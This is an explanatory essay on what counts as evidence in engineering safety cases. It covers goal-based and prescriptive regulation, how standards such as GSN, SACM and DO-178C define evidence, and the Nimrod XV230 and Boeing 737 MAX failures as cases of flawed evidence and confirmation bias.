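# What Counts as Evidence in Safety Assurance

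## Safety cases and the role evidence plays in them

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system or an insulin pump, is one whose failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage. In several industries, the organisation that builds or runs such a system must write a safety case before the regulator lets the system operate. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have since applied the same method to security, reliability and other properties, and the general term for these documents, including safety cases, is "assurance case".

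### Why regulators ask for one

Wilkinson (2002), writing in *Safety Cases* as an Australian offshore safety official, gives the usual reason for having the operator do the analysis rather than the regulator: whoever creates a risk should control it, and only the operator can know an installation well enough to do so. Inspectors can't be there all the time. They challenge the operator's analysis, then check on site that the controls exist and work. Once the regulator accepts the case, an operator who departs from it commits an offence. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case. While writing its own, one offshore operator discovered that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing this.

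In Britain, safety cases developed largely in response to accidents. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens, which no recent disaster had prompted, recommended that regulations set goals and that those who create risks control them. Two years later cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough and exploded, killing 28 people. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976, the European Community issued a directive that drew on the British work, and from 1984 British manufacturers with hazardous sites had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry remained outside these reforms until 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha disaster killed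 167 people and destroyed a major North Sea platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole industry. The resulting regulations, which the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), made it unlawful after November 1995 to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case.

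Reportable accidents in the British offshore industry then fell by more than 75% within a decade, according to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015). It is hard to say how much of the fall the safety cases caused. In a survey of 21 companies for the Health and Safety Executive, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence, and some managers thought the shock of the disaster had more influence than either.

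These early safety cases did not have to contain an argument in any strict sense. A nuclear safety case was a narrative about a design and the reasons for it. That began to change in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for its shutdown system. The engineers had no good way to cover computers in the narrative, so they added an explicit argument to explain how the evidence met the safety goals. For years people wrote such arguments as continuous prose, and reviewers struggled with them. Rushby quotes three engineers who complained in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument. In the same decade the requirements became stricter, and the argument had to have a visible structure that separated the reasoning from the evidence supporting it.

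### Prescriptive rules and goal-based rules

A regulator can tell people what to do or what to achieve. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires somebody to install a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires somebody to prevent people from falling over it, by a rail or any other means that works. British factory law has long used both kinds. Prescriptive regulations of 1965 prohibited anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal, requiring employers to fence every dangerous part of their machinery securely but leaving them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

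Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, set out three faults of prescriptive safety rules. A company that has carried out every listed action has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and the people who wrote them. The rules are based on past experience, so they may suit a new kind of design badly or even make it more dangerous. They also reflect the best practice at the time they were written, and eventually stop companies from adopting anything better.

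Aviation provides a good defence of prescriptive standards. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives that developers must meet for the most critical software. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, excluding faults in the requirements given to the software team, which the guidelines do not cover. He also admits that nobody really knows why the practices work, so the record is a good reason to trust them while new aircraft resemble old ones, but a much weaker one once the designs or methods change.

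According to Rushby, standards and guidelines generally list the evidence required but leave the claims and the argument unstated. The committee that wrote the list presumably had an argument in mind. A developer can take "evidence" to mean the items on the list, and an assessor can check that each one is present and in order. Some years earlier, the committee decided for everyone, rightly or wrongly, that those items are enough to show a system is safe.

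Without a prescribed list of evidence, both the developer and the assessor have a harder job. The developer has to choose what to present and explain why it is enough, and the assessor has to judge that explanation. Penny and colleagues met this problem while drafting goal-based rules for air traffic software. Service providers could use any of the many assurance standards from different industries, so the regulator needed its own way to decide what counted as sufficient argument and evidence. Penny and colleagues proposed five levels, with more rigorous arguments and evidence at the higher ones. The level would depend mainly on criticality, but they thought it should also reflect factors such as the novelty of the solution and the complexity of the organisation. They could not find a procedure for this that was suitable for a regulation, so they left the service provider to propose a level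 and the regulator to accept it. Contractors elsewhere were already having trouble with goal-based standards, because they were used to documenting their efforts and some found it difficult to produce convincing evidence about how the finished system behaved.

The two approaches mix in practice. A developer can cite compliance with a prescriptive standard as part of a goal-based case. Penny and colleagues call such compliance a useful source of evidence, but one that will probably need support from tests, analysis or field experience of the product itself.

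### Claims, arguments and items of evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the safety case is meant to support. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for the UK's nuclear inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, called subclaims. An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to its subclaims and, in the end, to the evidence.

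Evidence is harder to define. In the main text of its guide, the Office for Nuclear Regulation describes it as a set of facts intended to provide adequate confidence in a claim. An appendix describes it as the information that demonstrates that a claim is true, which a safety case usually presents as a reference to a document. Facts, information and documents are different sorts of thing, and adequate confidence is less than demonstration. Defining evidence by its place in an assurance case avoids choosing between these descriptions. An item of evidence is then whatever the case cites, without further argument, in support of a claim. Typical items are test reports, calculations and records of operating experience. On this definition, a document is not evidence until a case cites it in support of a claim. The inspectors' guide has a similar principle, that evidence has no value without an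 appropriate link to a claim.

A drug infusion pump makes a convenient example, and a realistic one, since the US Food and Drug Administration requires safety cases from the makers of such pumps. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a simplified case for a pump that delivers insulin. Here is a smaller version, with two of his three hazards and an invented test report under each:

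- Top claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - Subclaim: the design adequately addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below the safe minimum).
    - Item of evidence: a report of bench tests in which testers compared the insulin delivered with the dose requested.
  - Subclaim: the design adequately addresses the risk of hyperglycaemia (blood sugar above the safe maximum).
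    - Item of evidence: a report of tests in which testers blocked the tube and timed the pump's alarm.

The top-level argument is that a pump is adequately safe if its makers have dealt with each credible hazard. Several terms need defining before anyone can assess that. Hawkins defines "routine use" by the user's guide and the treatment guidelines, and "adequately safe" by the British requirement that risks be as low as reasonably practicable. The argument also depends on the list of hazards being complete. His list includes infection, but he imagines a report from earlier pumps of allergic reactions to the materials, which the list had missed. An omission like this could make the top-level claim false even if both test reports were faultless.

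Safety cases for real systems contain many claims, so many developers draw the argument as a diagram. Two notations are widely used. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the 1990s, mainly from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis. It has separate shapes for claims (called goals), the strategies that break them down, the cited evidence (called solutions), context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London consultancy, and has one type of node for each term in its name. The two notations look similar, but Rushby finds that they differ in emphasis, with CAE users writing more about why each step holds and GSN users relying more on the structure of the diagram.

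### Where the argument stops

Kelly's method for building a GSN argument has six steps. In the first five, the developer states a claim, clarifies its terms, picks a strategy, clarifies the strategy, and writes down the subclaims. The developer repeats these steps on each subclaim until, as Hawkins summarises it, every remaining claim can be supported by direct reference to evidence. The sixth step is to give that reference, and the evidence then "closes out" the claim, in the words of the inspectors' guide. In the pump example, a line runs from the subclaim about hypoglycaemia to a test report, and that branch of the argument ends there.

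That last line on the diagram often has no reasoning attached. GSN lets an author connect a claim directly to a document, and CAE allows this but discourages it. Rushby worries that readers will supply different reasons for a step when the author gives none. One reviewer of the pump might take the dosing report to mean that the pump does not over-deliver, while another might take it to mean only that one pump did not over-deliver at the settings the testers tried.

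In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list ways in which software tests can fail to support a claim. The test cases may not capture the safety requirements, or may leave parts of the software untested. The testers may depart from the procedure or unknowingly test the wrong version. Someone may corrupt the results between collecting and analysing them. A developer who cites a test report is therefore asserting that it is trustworthy and appropriate to the particular claim. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to defend that assertion in a "confidence argument", separate from the main argument so that neither overwhelms the other.

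This is an improvement, but a confidence argument also ends in citations. In their insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues consider whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. They answer that nobody has reported such defects in the word processor, and that tests of the pump would reveal any error in the document. A reader could then ask how reliably people report defects in word processors. The developer has to stop answering such questions at some point, and almost everyone would agree that this is a reasonable place to stop.

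Hawkins and colleagues accept that a developer could often keep generating evidence forever, and they offer two ways to decide when to stop. The first is to weigh the cost of removing a doubt against the risk it carries, which is sensible advice about where to direct effort. The second applies to the confidence argument, where the developer should keep breaking claims down until "no reasonable observer would deny that the artefact cited offers positive evidence". This standard is easy to meet. A single successful test of a drug pump is positive evidence that it doses correctly, but no regulator would approve the pump on that test alone.

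At its lowest level, every safety case cites evidence instead of giving further reasons, and all the claims above that level depend on this evidence. What justifies a developer in ending the argument there?

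## What safety standards say about evidence, and what they leave open

A developer could look in the safety standards for a rule on when to stop giving reasons and simply cite a document. Such a rule would depend on what evidence is. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) write in the NASA paper *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* that "evidence" has no commonly accepted parameters, in general or within particular fields.

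Their complaint could mean that standards never define evidence, that they define it so broadly that the definition excludes nothing, or that they contain no test of how much evidence is enough. A better glossary would fix the first two problems, but a developer with a perfect definition might still not know when to stop collecting evidence.

### Which standards define the word

McCardel and colleagues are referring to Defence Standard 00-56, in which Britain's Ministry of Defence sets safety requirements for military systems. They cite the 2017 edition for its requirement that a "body of evidence" support the argument, but the phrase was already in the 2007 edition. That edition defined a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for a system's safety in a given use and setting. The word "compelling" gives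 engineers something to aim for, but they would learn little from the definition about what evidence to include.

The wording has spread beyond defence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains GSN, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes an assurance case in very similar terms. The standard's glossary defines evidence as "information or objective artefacts being offered in support of one or more claims."

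A second definition comes from the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes modelling standards for software. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, is a common format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools. Version 2.4 is in beta, and version 2.3, from October 2023, remains the formal version. *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.0* defines evidence as "objective artifacts being offered in support of one or more claims", and OMG kept the word among its defined terms in a later working text. Two of the most widely used standards for assurance cases therefore define evidence in almost the same words.

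The international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, concentrates on how the parts of a case fit together. Its first part (2019), as quoted in SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that contains claims, arguments, a body of evidence and a justification of the method of reasoning. The second part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), specifies structure and terminology and leaves the choice of notation open. The glossary in SCSC's guidance takes its definitions of "assurance", "assurance case" and "claim" from the first part, but its definition of "evidence" from elsewhere. The entry for "evidence" is only eleven words long, while the entry for "claim" covers the property in question, the limits on its value, how long the claim applies, under what conditions, and the uncertainty about each.

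### Definitions that exclude nothing

Under both definitions, a thing becomes evidence when somebody offers it, which rules out little. SCSC's GSN standard illustrates irrelevance with the argument that a system is safe because the sky is blue. A photograph of the sky is an objective artefact, so if a developer cites it under the top claim of a safety case, it meets the definition of evidence as fully as a test report does. An SCSC reviewer would reject the argument as irrelevant, but the definition doesn't mention relevance.

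The word "objective" does little to restrict the GSN definition, because it applies only to artefacts, and "information" of any sort also counts. SACM omits "information" but still allows expert testimony, as well as test results, measurements and records about people.

One advantage of a definition this loose is that it separates whether something is evidence from whether it is good evidence. An assessor can call the photograph irrelevant, or a test report weak, without first arguing about vocabulary. Defining an item of evidence as whatever the case cites has the same advantage. The drawback is that "we have evidence" then means only "we have cited something", so a regulator whose rules require evidence in this sense is requiring only a citation.

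In *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, Nair and de la Vara define evidence more narrowly, as information or artefacts that contribute to confidence in a system's safe operation. This excludes the photograph. But the report of a badly run test can also make people more confident if they don't know how the test was run, so it counts as evidence if confidence means how sure people feel. If confidence means how sure they are entitled to be, nobody can apply the definition without first judging how good the report is, a judgement that SCSC and OMG left to the reviewer.

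### Standards that list what to produce

Other standards help the developer by specifying the material that a case must contain. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, developers build the safety case from "work products", the documents and results that development generates. According to the 2018 edition, as SCSC quotes it, developers should add these to the safety case as they become available. A manufacturer can plan the evidence years ahead because it comes from work the engineers have to do anyway.

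EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, prescribes the structure of the whole safety case, which has six parts. One part, the technical safety report, has six sections, including one on the effects of faults and one on safety qualification tests.

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories wrote for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, is deliberately less specific. SCSC described it in 2021 as a claim-based standard that prescribes the topics a safety case has to address, such as risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the qualification of software tools. A developer has to address whether a tool is reliable, for example, but decides what evidence would show that it is. This partly addresses the worry that a developer will leave out whatever is awkward, without specifying in advance what the best evidence about a driverless car will be.

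DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, comes closer than the other standards to defining when the work is complete. It sets objectives for each level of criticality, and a developer can tell when they have all been met. At the higher levels, someone independent must also review the work. Whether software that meets all the objectives is safe is a separate question.

None of this defines evidence. A list specifies what to include but doesn't cover anything else a developer might cite. It also doesn't distinguish between items under the same heading, such as a hazard analysis by an experienced team and one by a team that had never seen that type of aircraft.

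### How much is enough

In GSN, a developer who draws a line from a claim to an item of evidence is asserting, according to SCSC, that the evidence is "sufficient to establish the truth of the claim". OMG at least sometimes gives the corresponding link in SACM a weaker meaning. In the section on evidence, the link records a declaration that the cited material "helps establish the truth" of a claim, but in a more general passage OMG refers to asserting that there is "sufficient evidence" for one.

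The difference affects what a diagram means. For example, a line might join the report of bench tests on the infusion pump to the claim that the design adequately addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia. In GSN, the line means the developer holds that the tests are enough to establish the claim. Under SACM's weaker wording, it means only that the developer thinks the tests give some support, which hardly anyone would dispute. A tool that converts GSN to SACM could therefore weaken the developer's assertion without changing the diagram.

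OMG and SCSC agree that the developer declares that the evidence is enough, or that it helps, and readers decide whether to believe it. OMG notes that citing evidence for a claim "is itself an assertion on behalf of the user", and SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

SCSC does give those readers some advice. Its GSN standard sets out six attributes that bear on whether support is sufficient:

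- **Coverage:** evidence about some of the hazards cannot carry a claim about all of them.
- **Dependency:** two analyses add less than they seem to if both start from the same flawed model of the system.
- **Definition:** the claim may hold only under conditions too narrow to be useful, as with a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".
- **Directness:** a record of how engineers built a product is only indirect evidence about how the product behaves.
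- **Relevance:** tests of an earlier version of the software may not bear on the current one.
- **Robustness:** a result that clears the requirement by a wide margin is usually more reassuring than one that scrapes through, though a pessimistic analysis that just passes may persuade more than an optimistic one that passes easily.

The reviewer should then audit the evidence itself, checking that each item exists and supports what the case says it supports, and looking at how many mistakes it contains, who produced it, who reviewed it and with what tools.

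A reviewer who followed this advice would catch many problems, but it doesn't set a threshold for acceptance. Two assessors could agree on the coverage, directness and relevance of the pump's test report and still disagree about whether to accept the pump. The list is also in a part of the standard that SCSC labels informative, so a developer can ignore it and still conform.

GSN once had a special symbol for attaching a "criterion" to a claim, which stated when the author would regard the claim as properly supported. SCSC's example is 85% statement coverage, meaning that the tests have executed 85% of the program's statements. SCSC now discourages the symbol because an ordinary context box can hold the same text, but GSN does not require authors to state a criterion in either form.

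When OMG revised version 1.0 of SACM, its list of issues included a request for a vocabulary for standards of proof and a complaint that the argument model had no method of handling confidence. OMG closed both issues with no change.

SCSC acknowledges in its general guidance that standards often require developers to provide assurance but offer little help in judging whether a case is robust enough for its purpose. It wants each case to state its own acceptability criteria, both for how the system performs and for how confident one should be in that performance. Whoever writes the case should justify the criteria and then compare them with the findings. This would at least make the threshold visible, although the people who set it would usually also have to meet it. McCardel and colleagues' argument is strongest on this point. Definitions exist, and their looseness is defensible, but most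 of these texts don't tell a developer when a claim has enough support.

### What researchers have counted as evidence

If standards don't settle what evidence has to be, perhaps practice does. Nair and de la Vara tried to find out what the research literature treats as safety evidence, and how researchers organise and assess it. In January 2012 they ran a search across five academic publishers, which returned 2,200 papers. They screened the abstracts, searched selected conferences and journals by hand, and read the papers that remained. One author did most of the selection. A second rechecked a random sample of more than a tenth of the original results, along with every paper rejected at the last stage. After these checks, and the addition of seven papers that the team already knew, they had 171. (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), in *An extended systematic literature review on provision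 of evidence for safety certification*, later expanded the review; the counts here are from the original.)

They drew 49 types of evidence from these papers, each of which appeared in at least two. The types form a tree with two main branches, one for the development process, including plans and records of activities, and one for the product, including specifications, code and test results. Specifications of what causes hazards and results of risk analysis each appeared in 52% of the papers. Design specifications and requirements specifications each appeared in 21%, and results from testing a complete system appeared in only 2%.

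The percentages measure how often researchers mention a type of evidence, so they don't show that engineers seldom test complete systems. Nair and de la Vara couldn't tell whether the rarely mentioned types deserve more research or give practitioners little trouble. Frequent mention also doesn't show that a type of evidence is strong. A specification of hazard causes may show that a team looked for hazards, but by itself it doesn't show that they made the system safe.

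The review also counted methods. Of the 91 papers with a technique for structuring evidence, 85% organised it around an argument, 10% used formal data or process models, and 5% used document templates. A slightly smaller group of 88 papers had techniques for assessing evidence:

| Way of assessing evidence | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Qualitative judgement, mostly through argument | 64% |
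| Checklists | 19% |
| Numerical measures, mostly networks of probabilities | 10% |
| Formal logic, mainly to check consistency | 7% |

Some qualitative methods grade each item of evidence. One has four grades, from "supportive" up to "incontrovertible". A scale like this gives assessors a shared vocabulary, but they still have to decide which grade an item deserves and what grade of evidence a claim needs.

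The most common problem, raised in 53 of the 171 papers, was how to determine systematically what information a developer had to provide as evidence in a given field and under given standards. Another 26 papers covered differences in how credible or relevant items of evidence were, and 14 covered ambiguities in the standards. Researchers had proposed many remedies, but about 70% of the papers reported no validation and only 13% reported trials in actual projects, so a developer who adopts a method from this literature is probably among the first to use it on a real project.

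### The comparison with law

McCardel and colleagues accept that the law, within a single legal system, is a plausible exception to their complaint. In US federal courts, for example, one set of rules, the Federal Rules of Evidence, governs what a party may present. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which the photograph of the blue sky does not. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless another law or rule excludes it. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

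SCSC also borrows the idea of integrity from the law. A court can exclude forensic evidence, or give it less weight, if nobody can vouch for how investigators collected and analysed it. SCSC applies this idea to auditing test reports and analyses, but only as a reason to trust an item less, because nobody rules on whether evidence is admissible in a safety case before the assessor sees it.

It isn't obvious that anyone should decide which evidence is admissible in a safety case. A judge can protect a jury of laypeople from material they might overrate, but a safety assessor is a professional who has to read a report to find out what is wrong with it. Court cases also usually have two sides, each with a motive to find what the other would prefer to leave out, while a safety case normally has one author. The bigger danger is that the author never mentions an incident report that contradicts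 a claim, and no rule of admissibility would catch that. SCSC tells reviewers to ask what facts the case omits, and admits that this is among the hardest parts of the job because noticing an omission requires extensive knowledge of the field.

Admissibility doesn't decide the verdict either. Courts use standards of proof for that. A criminal jury in the United States must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases a claim need only be more likely true than not. These phrases are vague, and no one has turned them into a measurement, but a juror in a criminal trial can still tell from them that "probably guilty" is not enough to convict. An assessor working from the GSN standard has no comparable phrase, and OMG turned down the request to supply the vocabulary for one.

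### Reasons to leave the term open

Standards writers have some good reasons not to define evidence strictly. GSN is meant for arguments in any field, and the papers that Nair and de la Vara reviewed cite evidence as different as mathematical checks of pacemaker software and the service history of off-the-shelf components. A definition strict enough to exclude poor evidence about pacemakers could easily exclude good evidence about something else. Technology also changes faster than standards do. McCardel and colleagues mention neural networks as a technique that DO-178C's objectives may not suit.

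A fixed list also encourages people to aim at satisfying the list. SCSC wants the assurance case to inform decisions throughout a system's life, and warns against treating it as a document produced to meet an obligation. Numerical thresholds can be abused in the same way. Tests can reach 85% statement coverage by running the code while barely checking what it does, and a developer under pressure to hit the figure has a reason to write such tests.

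These are strong arguments against one fixed list of acceptable evidence for every system, but much weaker ones for leaving the threshold unstated in a particular case. According to Nair and de la Vara, if a supplier and an assessor haven't agreed beforehand on what they need, the supplier may fail to record details that the assessor later asks for, and then have to reconstruct them at considerable expense. The supplier may also put most of its effort into evidence that makes little difference, while the assessor struggles to gain enough confidence in the system.

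Both parties could avoid much of this by writing down, before the tests start, which results would be enough to support each claim and which would count against it. For the pump, they might agree how far the delivered dose may differ from the requested one, at which settings, and on how many pumps. The standards leave room for such an agreement, in a GSN context box or among SCSC's acceptability criteria, and it would suit the pump better than any general definition could. But it would be only as good as the parties' judgement, and an assessor who has agreed to too weak a criterion will find it awkward to ask for more once the results are in.

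## Safety cases that failed on their evidence

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a standard that requires safety cases to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". In March 2005, the ministry finished a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. Eighteen months later, one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case included several claims about the compartment where the fire started, and most were wrong.

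### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230 was flying over Helmand Province. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew had a warning of fire in the bomb bay and another of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, said in his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that no automatic extinguisher covered.

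*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the inquiry, traced the fire to a "dry bay", a space beside a fuel tank that should contain no fuel. A duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran through it. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, escaped through a valve further forward and run back along the fuselage into the bay, and that the next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling.

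If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The danger came from combining them, and it built up in stages. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a branch for extra air conditioning in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Engineers can easily miss such a hazard if they check one component at a time, so a safety case for the whole aircraft was a good opportunity to find it.

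### What was in the safety case

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the Review, compares the safety case with the aircraft on these points:

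| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system reduced the danger in this zone. | The zone had neither. |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines. | Crews routinely used it in flight, for extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all. |
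| In-service data made fuel leaks "improbable", with one coupling leak in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight. |
| Nothing about fuel from the valve running back into the bay. | Fuel had already escaped from the valve during refuelling and re-entered the fuselage further back. |

The safety case was also unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".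 Army Technology reported that the officer who had led that team accepted at the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had led to a missed chance to find the fault.

In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, the air-conditioning branch of the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Bad evidence and bad organisation

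Some of these were plain faults of evidence. Anyone who inspected the bay could have seen that it had no fire suppression system, and any Nimrod crew could have explained when they used the duct. The leak rate was a worse fault, because the safety case supported it with in-service data that contradicted it. If one leak in a million flying hours was a rate per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required more than 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night. For the valve, there was no evidence to criticise, because nobody had identified the hazard.

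The failure over hazard H73 was mainly organisational. The company's reports showed that the assessment of the duct was incomplete, and a reader could have seen that the hazard was still open without any theory of evidence. But the ministry had given the project to a fairly junior person without adequate supervision, its team did not read the reports carefully, and the independent adviser did not read them at all.

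The Nimrod safety case was wrong about the duct because those who wrote it did not consult the people who flew the aircraft. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where Nimrods were based, did not know that the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site. Most of those who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long service record is some evidence of safety, but the manufacturers had modified the aircraft twice during those years, and by 2005 it was old and flying more demanding missions.

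In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave also examines the ministry, which was under orders to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years while it supported wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He calls these pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss. A review team had warned in 1998 that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. In the notes of a meeting about the team's report, somebody dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus", using a demand for evidence to set aside a concern that proved justified. A strict definition of evidence might have made the warning easier to dismiss, if it had excluded what crews knew from experience but nobody had written up.

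Haddon-Cave concluded that the loss of XV230 would have been avoided if the safety case had been prepared "with proper skill, care and attention". He also identified other things that might have prevented it. For example, if the aircraft's replacement had not been delayed, XV230 would probably have been scrapped or stripped for conversion by 2006. He did not say that a better definition of evidence would have prevented the loss. A definition that required evidence to be accurate and relevant would have ruled out the leak rate, but only if somebody had checked that rate against the records.

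### Good tests of the wrong claim

The tests of the Boeing 737 MAX were real, and their results were probably accurate. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was unusually high. The specification allowed MCAS to act on one sensor, and to act again after a correction if the reading stayed high.

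Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Its engineers rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because they assumed pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counter it. They checked this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that they had simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, the same failure also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude.

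The simulator sessions supported the claim that pilots could cope with an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but to justify the hazard rating, Boeing needed to show that they could cope with everything a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The two claims are easy to confuse when a document cites "simulator tests" under a heading about pilot response. An auditor could have found no errors in those tests and still missed the problem. Rushby described a good record for aviation software, but that record excludes faults in requirements, such as this one.

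Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In 2020 a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Again, a definition of evidence probably wouldn't have made the difference, because the simulator results would have met any reasonable one. A written argument from the tests to the hazard rating might have exposed the gap if a reviewer knew what a sensor failure would do in the cockpit. Even that would have addressed only part of the problem, since the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including a miscalibrated replacement sensor and flight manuals that didn't mention MCAS.

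### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage people to overlook contrary evidence. She studied them while advising the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them as the solution for American industry, and she wrote a paper against the idea. Her first objection, which she summarised in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports a conclusion one already holds. She blamed it for errors in most of the published safety cases she had seen.

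A safety case can easily leave out unfavorable evidence. An engineer who has to support the claim that an infusion pump is adequately safe will look for documents to cite under it. A successful dosing test has an obvious place in the safety case diagram, but a nurse's complaint about a confusing display doesn't unless someone has already included a claim about the display.

The Nimrod safety case failed on its evidence. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task in writing it was to show from design data and other historical documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of the aircraft, complained that safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety", but he blamed this one for being done badly and called it the best opportunity to prevent the loss. He wanted the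 ministry to keep safety cases, write them in-house, make them shorter and rename them "Risk Cases". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* includes the claim that his inquiry counted reliance on safety cases among the major causes of the loss, which overstates his criticism.

Leveson prefers to require developers to follow a specified process. In Leveson's view, this prevents confirmation bias because developers don't choose what to show the regulator. Many of the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf work for the manufacturers, and in the same discussion Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers in this role didn't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades".

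The 737 MAX, four years later, was awkward for both of them. The House committee found that Boeing employees with this kind of delegated authority knew about the ten-second response and did not report it to the regulator. Whether the cause was confirmation bias or commercial pressure, the result was not exposed by a largely prescriptive process, in which people still had to choose which failures to simulate and which results to pass on.

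Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, makes a more direct comparison. Its author knew of companies that had submitted the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and had seen no systematic bias in how assessors approached safety cases. This is one practitioner's impression, but so is Leveson's remark about the published cases she had read. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees with Leveson that the problem is large, writing that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

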